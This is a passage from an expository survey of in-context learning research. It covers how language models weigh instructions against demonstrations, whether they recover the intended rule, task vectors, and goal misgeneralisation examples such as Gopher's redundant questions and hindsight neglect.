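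An instruction that is certainly relevant but vague, with a precision of about 0.52, is also worth 4.7 demonstrations at first. Its value changes quite differently as demonstrations are added, and after a hundred it adds almost nothing.

| Instruction, with five weights | Value before any demonstrations | Value after 100 | Value in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, precision 100 | 106 | 103 | 99.9 |
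| 90% reliable, precision 100 | 4.7 | 83.5 | 89.9 |
| Reliable, precision 0.52 | 4.7 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Reliable, precision 100 for three of the five weights | 3.2 | 44.0 | 59.9 |

The last row describes a partial instruction that omits two of the weights. Those two contribute an error of 20 regardless of what the instruction specifies for the other three. Three demonstrations without an instruction also leave two directions undetermined, so the partial instruction is worth roughly three demonstrations. Omitting even one weight reduces the instruction's initial value from 106 to 4.6.

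Demonstrations then supply what the instruction leaves out. After 100 demonstrations, the error without an instruction is about 0.053, spread evenly over the five weights. The instruction roughly halves the error for three of them, which lowers the total to about 0.036. Reaching that error without the instruction would take another 44 demonstrations. Only a precise instruction becomes more valuable as demonstrations accumulate. If the precision is 1 instead of 100, the value of the partial instruction falls from 2.9 to 0.6 over the same 100 demonstrations.

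### Small transformers and the reliability seen in training

Nguyen and colleagues trained transformers with 9.5 million parameters on these regression problems. The prompt included the instruction's suggested weights but not its precision or reliability, so each network had to learn those from its training data. When instructions were equally reliable in training and testing, the networks came close to the optimum. The largest shortfall was for fully reliable instructions with a precision of 10, which were equivalent to 14.3 demonstrations for the networks and 16.1 for the Bayes-optimal predictor on the same prompts.

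When the reliability of the instructions changed at test time, the networks kept using the reliability they had learned in training. Those trained with 90% reliability multiplied the suggested weights by about 0.88 even when every test instruction was relevant, and got only 60% of the possible value. Networks trained only on relevant instructions, however, lost almost nothing when one in ten test instructions was irrelevant and there were no demonstrations.

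From the sixth demonstration onward, however, these networks predicted worse with instructions than without them. They behaved as if every instruction were relevant, whatever the demonstrations showed. Networks trained with irrelevant instructions in just 1% of cases did not have this problem. A network apparently needs to be trained on some wrong instructions before it will use demonstrations to check instructions, although it is uncertain whether this applies to language models, whose training data contain many kinds of mistake.

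### Early doubts about whether models use instructions

What an instruction said often seemed to have little effect on the first language models that people prompted. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates, all with "yes" or "no" as the possible answers. Some described the task properly, some asked for a different task, such as deciding whether the text was sports news, and some inserted an unrelated remark about cooking stock.

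With 16 demonstrations, GPT-3 did about equally well on proper, misleading and irrelevant templates, and fell below 50% only when there was no text besides the two sentences. Most of the other models learned just as fast with irrelevant templates as with proper ones. But these other models learned by updating their weights on the examples, so their results are only indirect evidence about in-context learning.

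The GPT-3 result has two possible explanations. The model may not have used the instruction, or the demonstrations may already have identified the task, so even a predictor that used the instruction would have gained little from it. The tests without examples rule out the second explanation, and most models scored barely above chance in them. T0, a model trained on hundreds of written prompts, did better, but its 3-billion-parameter version did about as well with misleading templates as with proper ones. Only T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, distinguished all the types of template, and it still did surprisingly well with some misleading ones.

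Within about a year, the best models in the AmbiBench tests no longer showed this indifference to instructions. They relied heavily on an instruction that named the relevant category. It is harder to tell whether a model gives an instruction the right weight, because that requires knowing what the right weight is.

### Language models with a stated precision and reliability

Nguyen and colleagues made the right weight calculable by putting the precision into the prompt. The latent task was a single number, the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60. The demonstrations were draws from this distribution, and the model had to predict the next one. An instruction might add that the mean itself came from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 10. This is as precise as 60² ÷ 10² = 36 demonstrations, so with n demonstrations that average ȳ, the Bayesian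 prediction is

(36 × 510 + n × ȳ) ÷ (36 + n)

For the two draws 548 and 431, which average 489.5, this gives a prediction of about 509. If the stated standard deviation were 30, the instruction would count as much as only four demonstrations, and the prediction would be about 503.

They tested six models on 200 such tasks. The table shows results for the more precise instruction, with and without written reasoning before the answer. The value is the median over prompts with one, two and four demonstrations. The error is the root-mean-square distance from the true mean after four demonstrations.

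| Predictor | Value without reasoning | Value with reasoning | Error without reasoning | Error with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian calculation | 34.6 | 34.6 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 18.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 18.1 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | 24.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | undefined | 26.0 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | undefined | 23.7 | 11.0 |
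| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 28 | not tested | 10.1 |

Without reasoning, no model got more than a third of the benefit that the instruction offered. The models gave too much weight to the demonstrations, so adding more sometimes increased their error. GPT-6 Sol's error rose from 15.2 with one demonstration to 18.4 with four. With reasoning, four of the six models predicted almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Two values are undefined because no number of demonstrations in the test brought those models' error as low as the instruction did. Their error stayed higher because they averaged long lists of numbers badly.

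A more precise instruction also suggests a more accurate mean, so a model could do well by trusting all instructions equally. To test whether models did this, Nguyen and colleagues kept the accurate means but raised the stated standard deviation from 10 to 30. The value fell to 13.7 for the Bayesian calculation and to between 11 and 14 for GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B with reasoning. These models were therefore using the stated precision.

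Next, the prompt included a warning that the instruction had a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the mean could be any whole number from 100 to 999 with equal probability. In the weighted results, one instruction in ten was irrelevant. The instruction was now worth 5.0 demonstrations to a Bayesian predictor, but only 0.3 to one that kept the probability of the instruction being right at 90% whatever the demonstrations showed. With reasoning, it was worth 5.0 demonstrations to Opus 4.6, 4.8 to GPT-6 Sol and 3.2 to Haiku 5.5, so all three must have used the demonstrations to check the instruction. Without reasoning, it was worth only about 1 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol.

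This checking depended on whether the prompt gave the range of possible means. When the warning gave the instruction a 50% chance of being right and described the mean only as otherwise "unknown", GPT-6 Sol's reliance on the instruction hardly varied with the evidence. When the prompt gave the range, the model's reliance varied almost exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Part of the reason is that Bayes' rule requires the probability of the demonstrations if the instruction is wrong, which the vaguer warning doesn't determine.

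### Instructions in words

People rarely state a standard deviation when they ask for something, and informal wording already caused problems in the number task. When the instruction was written as "Mean: 510 ± 30", Haiku 5.5 mostly repeated the stated mean, even when it reasoned first. This is not clearly an error, because the meaning of the 30 is ambiguous.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore designed a task that has verbal instructions but still has an exact Bayesian answer. The model sorts messages into two folders. Each message has six properties, such as whether it requests a payment or concerns travel. A rule specifies two properties and whether each must be present or absent for a message to go into folder A, so there are 60 possible rules.

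One kind of note named one of the two properties, which left 20 of the 60 rules. Before any demonstrations, this note does not improve predictions, because a quarter of the 20 rules send any given message to folder A, the same share as among all 60. After two sorted messages, the note helps as much as 1.4 more sorted messages would. An instruction can therefore rule out two thirds of the candidate rules without improving predictions until demonstrations are given.

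A more specific note narrowed the possible rules to two. Given alongside two sorted messages, it helped the Bayesian predictor as much as 11.4 more sorted messages would have. The equivalent was 9.9 messages for Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 for GPT-6 Sol, both with reasoning. When a note had a 50% chance of being wrong, most of the two models' predictions were closer to those of a predictor that updated its trust in the note than to those of a predictor that kept its trust fixed.

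The effective sample size compares a model only with itself, so a high value can mean that the model is bad at using demonstrations. The specific note had an even higher value for GPT-6 Sol without reasoning, 13.5 messages, but the model's average squared error with the note was 0.130, against 0.027 for the Bayesian predictor. The model learned so slowly from sorted messages that it needed many of them to match even this poor result.

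As in the tests by Filbry and colleagues, the prompts in these small artificial tasks usually stated the prior. So the results don't show how well a model judges the reliability of an ordinary request, which seldom includes a percentage.

### Instructions that fit the model badly

In the regression model, an instruction points to one task and nearby alternatives, but some instructions name several separate candidates. If an instruction says that a certain weight is either 3 or −3, the variance is 9, barely below the 10 without an instruction, so the instruction adds little precision. Yet a single demonstration with an input of 1 would usually show which value is correct, because the output would be close to one or the other. Nguyen and colleagues suggest representing such instructions as a mixture with a separate peak for each candidate. Lin and colleagues' lists are an extreme case because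 every rule has its own entry.

In the model, an instruction is also either entirely relevant or entirely irrelevant, whereas an outdated style guide may be right about headings and wrong about length. If demonstrations contradict one part of the guide, the predictor will give less weight to all of it, including the parts that are still correct. Avoiding this would require a separate probability of relevance for each part. The model also makes irrelevant instructions point to random tasks, but a mistaken instruction often describes a task similar to the correct one. Detecting an instruction for last year's version of a task would take more demonstrations than detecting one for a completely different task.

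The inputs in the regression model vary in every direction, so the demonstrations eventually test every part of an instruction. But when the writer shows animals only outdoors and people only indoors, the demonstrations can't distinguish labeling by place from labeling by subject. After the instruction "label by place", the probability of the outdoor rule stays at 0.95 however many demonstrations that writer adds, even if the instruction is wrong.

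## Predicting correctly without recovering the task

A model can answer nearly every query correctly while following the wrong rule. Suppose the intended rule for the AmbiBench sentences is "X if the place is outdoors", but a model follows "X if the place is outdoors, unless the subject is a duck". One sentence in twenty is about a duck, and half of those have an outdoor setting, so the model mislabels 2.5% of sentences. It has a 44% chance of a perfect score on 32 random queries.

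A model predicts correctly when it gives the right output for a query. It has recovered the task if the rule it inferred gives the right output for every possible input, however the model might word that rule. When the demonstrations fit several rules, it isn't surprising if a model predicts well without recovering the task. We learn more about the model from experiments where the demonstrations fit only one rule, because a failure to find that rule can't be due to a lack of evidence.

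### Rules that the demonstrations single out

Liu and colleagues tested 48 rules, using prompts whose 100 or 200 demonstrations fit only the right rule, except in one case where one other rule also fit. Each demonstration labeled an item as HELP or HURT, and the label depended on at most four of the item's seven or eight attributes. Depending on the type of rule, an item was labeled HELP if it met all of the rule's conditions, any of them, or at least a certain number.

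Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters first labeled new items, half of them HELP and half HURT. Then, given the same demonstrations in a separate prompt, they stated the rule by listing the attributes that mattered and the levels allowed for each. The prompt specified how the conditions combined.

The models labeled 67% to 83% of new items correctly, depending on the model and the type of rule. The rules they stated gave the right label for only 50% to 63% of those items, and guessing would give 50%. Only Qwen2.5-72B stated a rule equivalent to the right one, and it did so in 6% of cases for one type of rule.

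The models never listed exactly the right attributes. On average they listed between 6.6 and 7.5, nearly all of the available attributes. When they gave the wrong levels for a relevant attribute, they usually allowed too many. If meeting any one condition is enough for HELP, these errors make the stated rule far too broad. With seven listed attributes and two of three levels allowed for each, only one random item in 2,187 would fail every condition and not be labeled HELP.

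The check for rival rules covered only certain sets of levels, such as "low or medium" but not "low or high", and the prompt didn't mention this restriction. Adding more candidate rules to the check wouldn't justify the models' errors, though. Even the best set of stated rules mislabeled 37% of new items on average, and a rule with that error rate has practically no chance of fitting 100 demonstrations. Most of the stated rules must therefore have contradicted demonstrations in the prompt.

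The models also predicted less accurately than the evidence allowed. With 100 demonstrations, 99.9% of the queries had only one possible answer, so an ideal predictor would have been right almost every time. When given the right rule in plain English, the models applied it reasonably well, labeling 76% to 100% of items correctly.

### Supplying part of the answer

Liu and colleagues then added parts of the correct rule to the prompt. The table shows how often the models stated the whole rule correctly, as a range over the four models:

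| Information added to the demonstrations | All conditions required | Any condition enough | Certain number required |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–6% | 0% | 0% |
| Number of conditions | 0–9% | 0% | 0% |
| Relevant attributes | 19–84% | 0% | 0% |
| Allowed levels, without the attributes | 0–6% | 0–9% | 0% |
| Relevant attributes and their levels | 97–100% | 81–100% | 0–100% |
| The same, with a wrong extra level for each attribute | 31–97% | 0–38% | 0–16% |

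Knowing the relevant attributes helped only when HELP required every condition to be met. A simple method that works for these rules is allowing each attribute only the levels it has in the HELP examples. Under the other two types of rule, an item can fail one condition and still be HELP, so this method soon allows every level. The models may have used a similar method, which would also explain why they allowed too many levels.

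For the first two types, the attributes and levels together are the complete rule, so the high scores in the fifth row show little more than an ability to copy. The last row is a better test because the demonstrations contradict the extra levels, so a model that checked the supplied rule against the demonstrations would have removed those levels. Recovery fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and rule type, and in the twelfth it was already zero. Like the small transformers that treated every instruction as correct, these models mostly relied on the prompt's description of the rule.

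### Training a model to state rules

A much smaller model can learn to state these rules. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 rules that required a certain number of conditions, and tested it on rules with other combinations of attributes:

| Training | Correct predictions | Rules recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% |
| Stating rules | 50% | 96% |
| Stating rules and predicting labels | 98% | 97% |

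The model trained on both also recovered 94% and 98% of rules of the two types it had not seen in training. Seven billion parameters are therefore enough for this problem, and the larger models' failures probably reflect how their training taught them to use demonstrations. No version was trained only on predictions, so it is unclear whether learning to state rules improved the predictions.

The second row of the table shows the reverse of the original gap, a model that could state almost every rule but labeled items no better than chance. Its ability to state the rule evidently did not affect its answers to queries.

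### Answering from similar examples

*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) had already found a gap between prediction and recovery with a different kind of rule, one that transforms lists of digits. The rule [A, B, C] → [B + C, B + C, C], for example, turns [3, 4, 7] into [11, 11, 7]. After five examples with three digits each, GPT-4o stated the rule correctly 41% of the time and transformed a new list correctly 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5 the figures were 44% and 79%.

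Li and colleagues conclude that the models seldom rely on a rule. One of their arguments is that the models needed fewer examples to answer a query than to state the rule, whereas a model that followed a rule would find the rule first. But a Bayesian predictor also needs fewer examples to answer a query, since examples often determine the answer before they determine the rule. Li and colleagues also didn't check that the five examples fit only one rule, so ambiguity may account for some of the models' wrong statements of the rule.

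Their evidence on similarity is stronger. With lists of five digits, GPT-4o got 84% of queries right when every digit in the examples was within 1 of the corresponding digit in the query, 49% when every digit differed by more than 1, and 66% with random examples. A model that had found the rule would probably do about as well with distant examples as with nearby ones. When GPT-4o answered one query correctly, it was usually right on very similar queries and less often right on distant ones.

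Comparing a query with similar demonstrations could also produce the pattern that Liu and colleagues found. An item that shares most of its attribute levels with several HELP items is probably HELP too, and a model can use this similarity to predict the label without inferring which attributes matter.

### Reasoning before stating a rule

In these experiments, written reasoning often didn't help a model find the rule. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason first, its accuracy on new lists fell from 76% to 57%, while its success at stating the rule rose only from 46% to 50%. Liu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from asking models to reason or to criticise and revise their first answer.

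*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect. The study gave eight models transcripts of chess, poker, dice games and blackjack that included hidden special rules, such as a chess piece that could move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. On one of the special chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the corresponding reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time. The most common error in the written reasoning was doing arithmetic on things like card suits or chess pieces, which accounted for 40% to 61% of failures.

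This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Two of the four reasoning models had only 32 billion parameters, and a third was a "mini" version. Each chess piece was guaranteed only three appearances in the transcripts, so several rules may fit the examples. Jin and colleagues also used GPT-4o to score only the rules the models stated, so their results don't show how reasoning affected prediction.

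*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) reported contrary evidence after testing 12 models on a game in which the player proposes examples to discover a hidden rule. Reasoning models generally did better, although none came close to the best possible performance. The most successful models proposed examples that could prove their current guess wrong.

The studies agree more closely that checking helps. In MIRAGE, the most effective method had GPT-4o propose five rules, tested each one on the examples and returned the errors to the model for up to three rounds. This raised the share of correctly stated rules from 46% to 66%. Jin and colleagues also got better results by giving the reasoning a fixed structure with a verification step, along with worked examples and a length limit. Newer models can calculate a posterior almost exactly when the prompt lists the hypotheses, but in these tasks they also have to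 think of the right rule.

### Whether the stated rule is the one in use

The main objection to these experiments is that a model may use a rule it cannot state. People can judge whether a sentence in their own language is grammatical without being able to explain why. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the stated rules contradicted 32% to 39% of the models' correct predictions and corrected far fewer of their wrong ones. The stated rules can't have produced the predictions, so they are little help in working out how the models made them.

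But whatever rules the models stated, their predictions show that they weren't reliably applying the right one. They were wrong on 17% to 33% of queries, nearly all of which had only one possible answer.

One way to test whether a model has recovered a task, without asking it to state the rule, is therefore to give it more queries on that task. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège et al., 2026) does this with puzzles in which a model sees three pairs of colored grids, infers how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and transforms new grids in the same way. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of ten queries on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. Mondorf and colleagues checked by hand that three pairs were enough to infer each rule, which is a weaker guarantee than listing every rival rule.

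A model's answers can match its stated rule much more closely when it gives both at once. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models for a rule and an output grid in the same response. The grid followed the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. About 27% of the correct grids from OpenAI's o3 came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with about 7% for people, though the researchers couldn't classify roughly 19% of the human rules.

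In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the color in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the least frequent colors, sorted them by the numbers that stood for them in the prompt, and returned the one with the second-smallest number. This rule gave the right answer to the query. The problem here was ambiguity, since both rules fitted the demonstrations.

A model that states a rule correctly may still use it inconsistently. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on similar puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual format, the models took five additional tests: writing a program for the rule, recognising valid examples, creating a new one, repairing a faulty one and working backwards from an output. They solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual format but passed all five additional tests on only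 21% to 58%. Some of this drop comes from requiring five passes, since a model with an independent 90% chance on each test would pass all five 59% of the time. But the models also often contradicted their own rule even when their program for it was correct, which is stronger evidence of inconsistency.

Stating a rule and acting on it are still related. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), models had to infer which weapon would defeat a guardian or which steps to take from earlier adventures that contained enough information to determine the rule. Models that explained the rule better also tended to succeed in fewer attempts, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 48 model-task combinations. On several tasks, success rose until there were enough adventures to determine the rule and then levelled off, as expected if the models had inferred it. But some models did fairly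 well even though they could barely state the rule, and on one task their success followed the odds of guessing correctly among items from the earlier adventures.

*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) also reports that models with more accurate rules give more accurate answers. This correlation could arise because more capable models are better at both.

### Task vectors and function vectors

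Researchers can also look for the task inside the network instead of asking the model to describe it. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues introduced task vectors, and Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors. Both methods condense the demonstrations into a single list of numbers, but *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes them by where those numbers come from. A task vector comes directly from the activations that pass from layer to layer, and a function vector comes from a set of attention heads that strongly affect the answer.

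To test a task vector, researchers run the model on a prompt with demonstrations and save the vector. They then give the model a new query without demonstrations and insert the saved vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts the test as a success if the model does better than without the vector and about as well as with the original demonstrations. The vector can't contain the answer, because the model had not seen the query when the vector was saved.

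*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports average accuracy between 7% and 14% without demonstrations for five groups of tasks. Inserting a task vector raised it to 62% for translation and 85% for algorithmic tasks, but only to 42% for a group of one-to-one mappings. A task vector can therefore transfer much of what a network needs for a task from one prompt to another.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* finds that the function vector for a prompt is close to a weighted sum of contributions from the separate demonstrations. The network gives more weight to demonstrations that help identify the task. For example, "go" → "went" helps identify a past-tense task, unlike "put" → "put".

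Mondorf and colleagues compared the internal states that different puzzles produced in Qwen3.5-27B. Puzzles that used the same operation, such as recoloring or moving objects, tended to produce similar states even when their exact rules differed. In the layer where this was clearest, a puzzle's state was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Mondorf and colleagues did not test whether the model uses this similarity to solve the puzzles. Even if it does, it would still have to work out which objects to recolor or move.

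### Which rule a vector carries

Suppose a researcher extracts a vector from a prompt that shows animals only outdoors and people only indoors. The vector might carry the animal rule, the outdoor rule or a mixture, and any of these would correctly label the writer's other sentences. Researchers usually test a vector by measuring its accuracy on queries, which can't distinguish these possibilities unless some queries put animals indoors or people outdoors. A vector that carried the outdoor rule with an exception for ducks would also pass almost every test.

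Inserting the vector into a prompt with the query "The researcher is in the meadow" would distinguish between the two main rules, but the researcher could learn as much by adding that query to the original prompt. The researcher could learn more by comparing the vector with vectors from prompts that clearly demonstrate either the animal rule or the outdoor rule. If it resembled one of them much more closely, that would be evidence about which rule the ambiguous prompt had mainly activated. Since the demonstrations' contributions roughly add up, the vector might also lie between the two.

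Similarity alone wouldn't show that the model uses the difference. The researcher would also have to change the vector and check whether the answer to the meadow query changed, much as other experimenters altered a model's estimate of a user's flight preferences.

No such test can separate two wordings of the same task, such as "X if the place is outdoors" and "Y if the place is indoors, X otherwise". Which wording a model represents would matter only if someone added a place that is neither clearly indoors nor clearly outdoors, such as a covered porch.

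## From ambiguous prompts to misgeneralised intent

If a prompt's writer meant the animal rule but the model infers the outdoor rule, the model may apply that rule perfectly and still mislabel "The researcher is in the meadow". More practice with such sentences wouldn't help, because the model is performing a different task from the one the writer wanted. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, and they first described it in agents trained by reinforcement learning.

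### Wrong goals and missing abilities

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

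Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as an agent earning little reward in a new environment because it appears to pursue a different reward, while still acting capably. An agent that gets stuck or runs into enemies has a capability failure instead. To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare the hypothesis that the agent is optimising some reward with the hypothesis that it is following a fixed program with no aim. If the agent's actions are more probable under the first hypothesis, an observer can use Bayes' rule to infer the reward from them.

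Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the definition to any system that learns. They call a model capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt, would make it perform the task well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task there but accomplishes a different one instead. The model needn't represent a goal internally or have anything like a desire.

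In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the new partner and collected penalties.

In a prompt, the demonstrations correspond to the training levels and the query to the new environment. A model misgeneralises intent when it competently carries out a task that fits the prompt but is not the one the writer intended.

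### Gopher's redundant questions

Shah and colleagues produced such a failure with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind. Their prompt begins by describing a computer system that evaluates expressions with "zero or more unknown variables", asking for the values of any unknowns before giving the result. Ten sample dialogues follow, each about an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as q + f. In each dialogue, the computer asks for the two values one at a time and then gives the answer.

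The researchers tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. At each turn, they measured the probabilities Gopher assigned to asking another question and to giving an answer. It behaved as intended with one, two or three unknowns, but still asked a question when there were none. For example, given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and, after the user replied that 6 was 6, answered 8.

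| Unknowns in the expression | Questions if it asks for each unknown | Questions if it asks at least once | Questions if it always asks twice | Gopher's typical behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 (as in all ten dialogues) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

All three rules fit the ten dialogues. Gopher did not ask two questions every time, so it had connected the questions with the unknowns. That left two possible rules. The intended one was to ask for each unknown, and the one Shah and colleagues attribute to Gopher was to ask at least once before answering. The user's reply of "6" added no information, because Gopher already had everything it needed to work out 6 + 2. Gopher made arithmetic mistakes in other dialogues, but those don't explain the redundant questions.

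The whole prompt was less ambiguous than its dialogues alone. The opening description allows for zero unknowns, in which case it calls for no questions, so a reader who trusted it could have ruled out every task but the intended one. Gopher evidently gave the description too little weight. Because Gopher wasn't trained to follow instructions, the result is weak evidence about current models. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that even recent models rely too heavily on demonstrations when they answer without reasoning first.

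A more modest possibility is that Gopher just continued a pattern, since the computer's first reply begins with "What's" in all ten dialogues. This would still count as goal misgeneralisation, because the definition concerns only behavior, but the word "goal" would imply more than the experiment shows.

### From several tasks to a wrong answer

The general argument that ambiguous prompts lead to misgeneralised intent runs as follows:

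1. The prompt fits several tasks.
2. The model's choice among them follows its training and not the writer's intent.
3. Some of the queries are ones for which these tasks give different answers.
4. The model carries out the task it has chosen competently.

If all this is true and the model's choice differs from the writer's, the model will competently do something the writer didn't mean.

Real prompts often contain more evidence of the intended task than a few labeled sentences. They also include instructions, earlier messages and attached documents, and a model that uses all of these has fewer tasks to choose from. Gopher's prompt shows that the evidence can be present and still have too little effect. Better models may avoid this failure of inference, which differs from the case where nothing in the prompt favors the intended task.

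The claim about training is too strong, because people wrote most of the training text and developers then train models on human judgements of their answers. A model's prior should therefore resemble what people usually mean, which is probably why models chose sentiment when a prompt about film reviews fitted both sentiment and punctuation. However, a model with this prior will still misread the occasional writer who does mean punctuation, and the tests with conflicting images showed that the priors of models and people don't always match.

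The intended task and the one the model infers may disagree on only a few queries. Suppose a fifth of prompts fit a second task as well as the intended one, the model picks the wrong task for a tenth of those, and the two tasks disagree on 5% of queries. Then only one answer in a thousand is wrong for this reason. But these errors all come from 2% of the prompts, and a company that used one of those prompts for a million customer messages would get 50,000 wrong answers. Testing the prompt on queries like the demonstrations wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the two tasks agree on the demonstrations.

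Competence makes the errors more systematic and sometimes more harmful. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an invented assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. In both of its examples, Alice picks a non-stop night flight over two flights with a stop. She really ranks flights by

−cost − 5 × stops − 3 × (1 if at night)

but the same choices also fit

cost − 5 × stops + 2 × (1 if at night)

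Suppose she can choose between two non-stop flights, a daytime flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 8. Her real scores for them are −4 and −11, so she prefers the daytime flight. The assistant that learned the other formula scores them 4 and 10 and books the night flight. Choosing at random would have given her the flight she prefers half the time. Between two non-stop flights, this assistant picks the one she likes less, unless the choice is between a daytime flight and a night flight and the daytime flight costs between 2 and 3 more.

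A system can be good at carrying out tasks without being good at working out which task was intended. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans with two learned components, one that predicts the results of actions and one that scores those results. If the scoring is biased, better predictions only make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcome. A language model isn't clearly divided in this way, so training that improves its performance on tasks may also improve its reading of prompts, though this needs to be tested empirically.

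### Hindsight neglect in larger and newer models

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the 11 winners among 99 entries. They classify two as tasks whose prompts contain correct but misleading demonstrations.

In one of these, called hindsight neglect, ten demonstrations each describe a bet and ask whether the person made the right decision. The intended rule depends on the bet's expected value, the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. But in all ten demonstrations, people who took good bets won and people who took bad bets lost, so the rule "yes if the person won money" fits the demonstrations just as well.

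The query separates the two rules. In one example, David plays a game with a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of earning 5, and he earns 5. The expected value is 0.06 × 5 − 0.94 × 50 = −46.70 dollars, so the right answer is no, even though he won. People who checked a sample of at least 50 queries for the organisers always gave the intended answers. Small models scored about 50%, and many larger ones scored well below that. McKenzie and colleagues explicitly connect this with goal misgeneralisation.

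In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested four sizes of Google's PaLM. The table gives the share of queries that each model answered by expected value. Each query had only two possible answers, so the rest of the model's answers matched the outcome rule.

| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
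| With a randomly chosen solved problem added | 53.0% | 21.3% | 62.5% | 84.1% |
| With one fixed solved problem added | 54.0% | 14.0% | 61.3% | 86.7% |
| With the same fixed problem and its reasoning | 54.9% | 56.5% | 90.8% | 97.1% |

Wei and colleagues speculate that the smallest model could apply neither rule, the 8-billion-parameter model could apply the easier one, and the largest could ignore the easier rule and apply the intended one. On this account, misgeneralisation is a stage that models pass through as they improve.

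The randomly chosen problem came from the test set, so the two rules gave different answers to it. The problem was evidence for expected value, but the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy hardly changed. Adding written reasoning to the fixed problem had a much larger effect, perhaps because the reasoning stated the rule or showed the model how to calculate.

GPT-4 did well on hindsight neglect, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on this task and on the other winner with misleading demonstrations. They report that most of the models reached near-perfect accuracy, however long they reasoned.

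This is good evidence that better models use more of the prompt. The demonstrations in the hindsight neglect task fit two rules, judging a decision by its expected value or by its outcome. But the question "Did David make the right decision?" favors expected value, since a decision can be wrong even if it turns out well. A model can use this wording to reject the outcome rule.

Two other tasks from the contest look similar but don't involve an ambiguous prompt. In repetitive algebra, nine solved equations have the answer 39, a tenth has the answer 35, and the query's answer is 39 again. Larger models in some families tended to repeat the 35, even though the demonstrations rule out copying the previous answer, which would give 39 for the tenth equation. PaLM, however, improved steadily with size, from 22.0% to 90.6%. The other task asked models to round a number to a given number of significant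 digits, and some large models consistently rounded to that number of decimal places instead. The instruction was clear, but the models substituted a related task, which McKenzie and colleagues also call a form of goal misgeneralisation.

Greater ability can't help if the prompt lacks the necessary evidence. Gema and colleagues showed this with data on students' study hours and grades, which correlated positively across all students (0.63) but negatively within each group (about −0.96). When the examples in the prompt came from the same group as the query, the models' typical error was 0.2 to 0.25. When they came from another group, it was 1.2 to 1.5, and it stayed there as the reasoning grew from 100 to 20,000 tokens. Each group's grades follow a different line, so examples from one group give little evidence of where another group's line lies. Using examples from a mix of groups reduced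 the error to 0.5 to 0.65.

Longer reasoning can even lead a model away from a sensible prior. In a related test without examples, several models relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress as they reasoned longer. Giving them a few examples largely corrected this.

### Broad effects of a few bad examples

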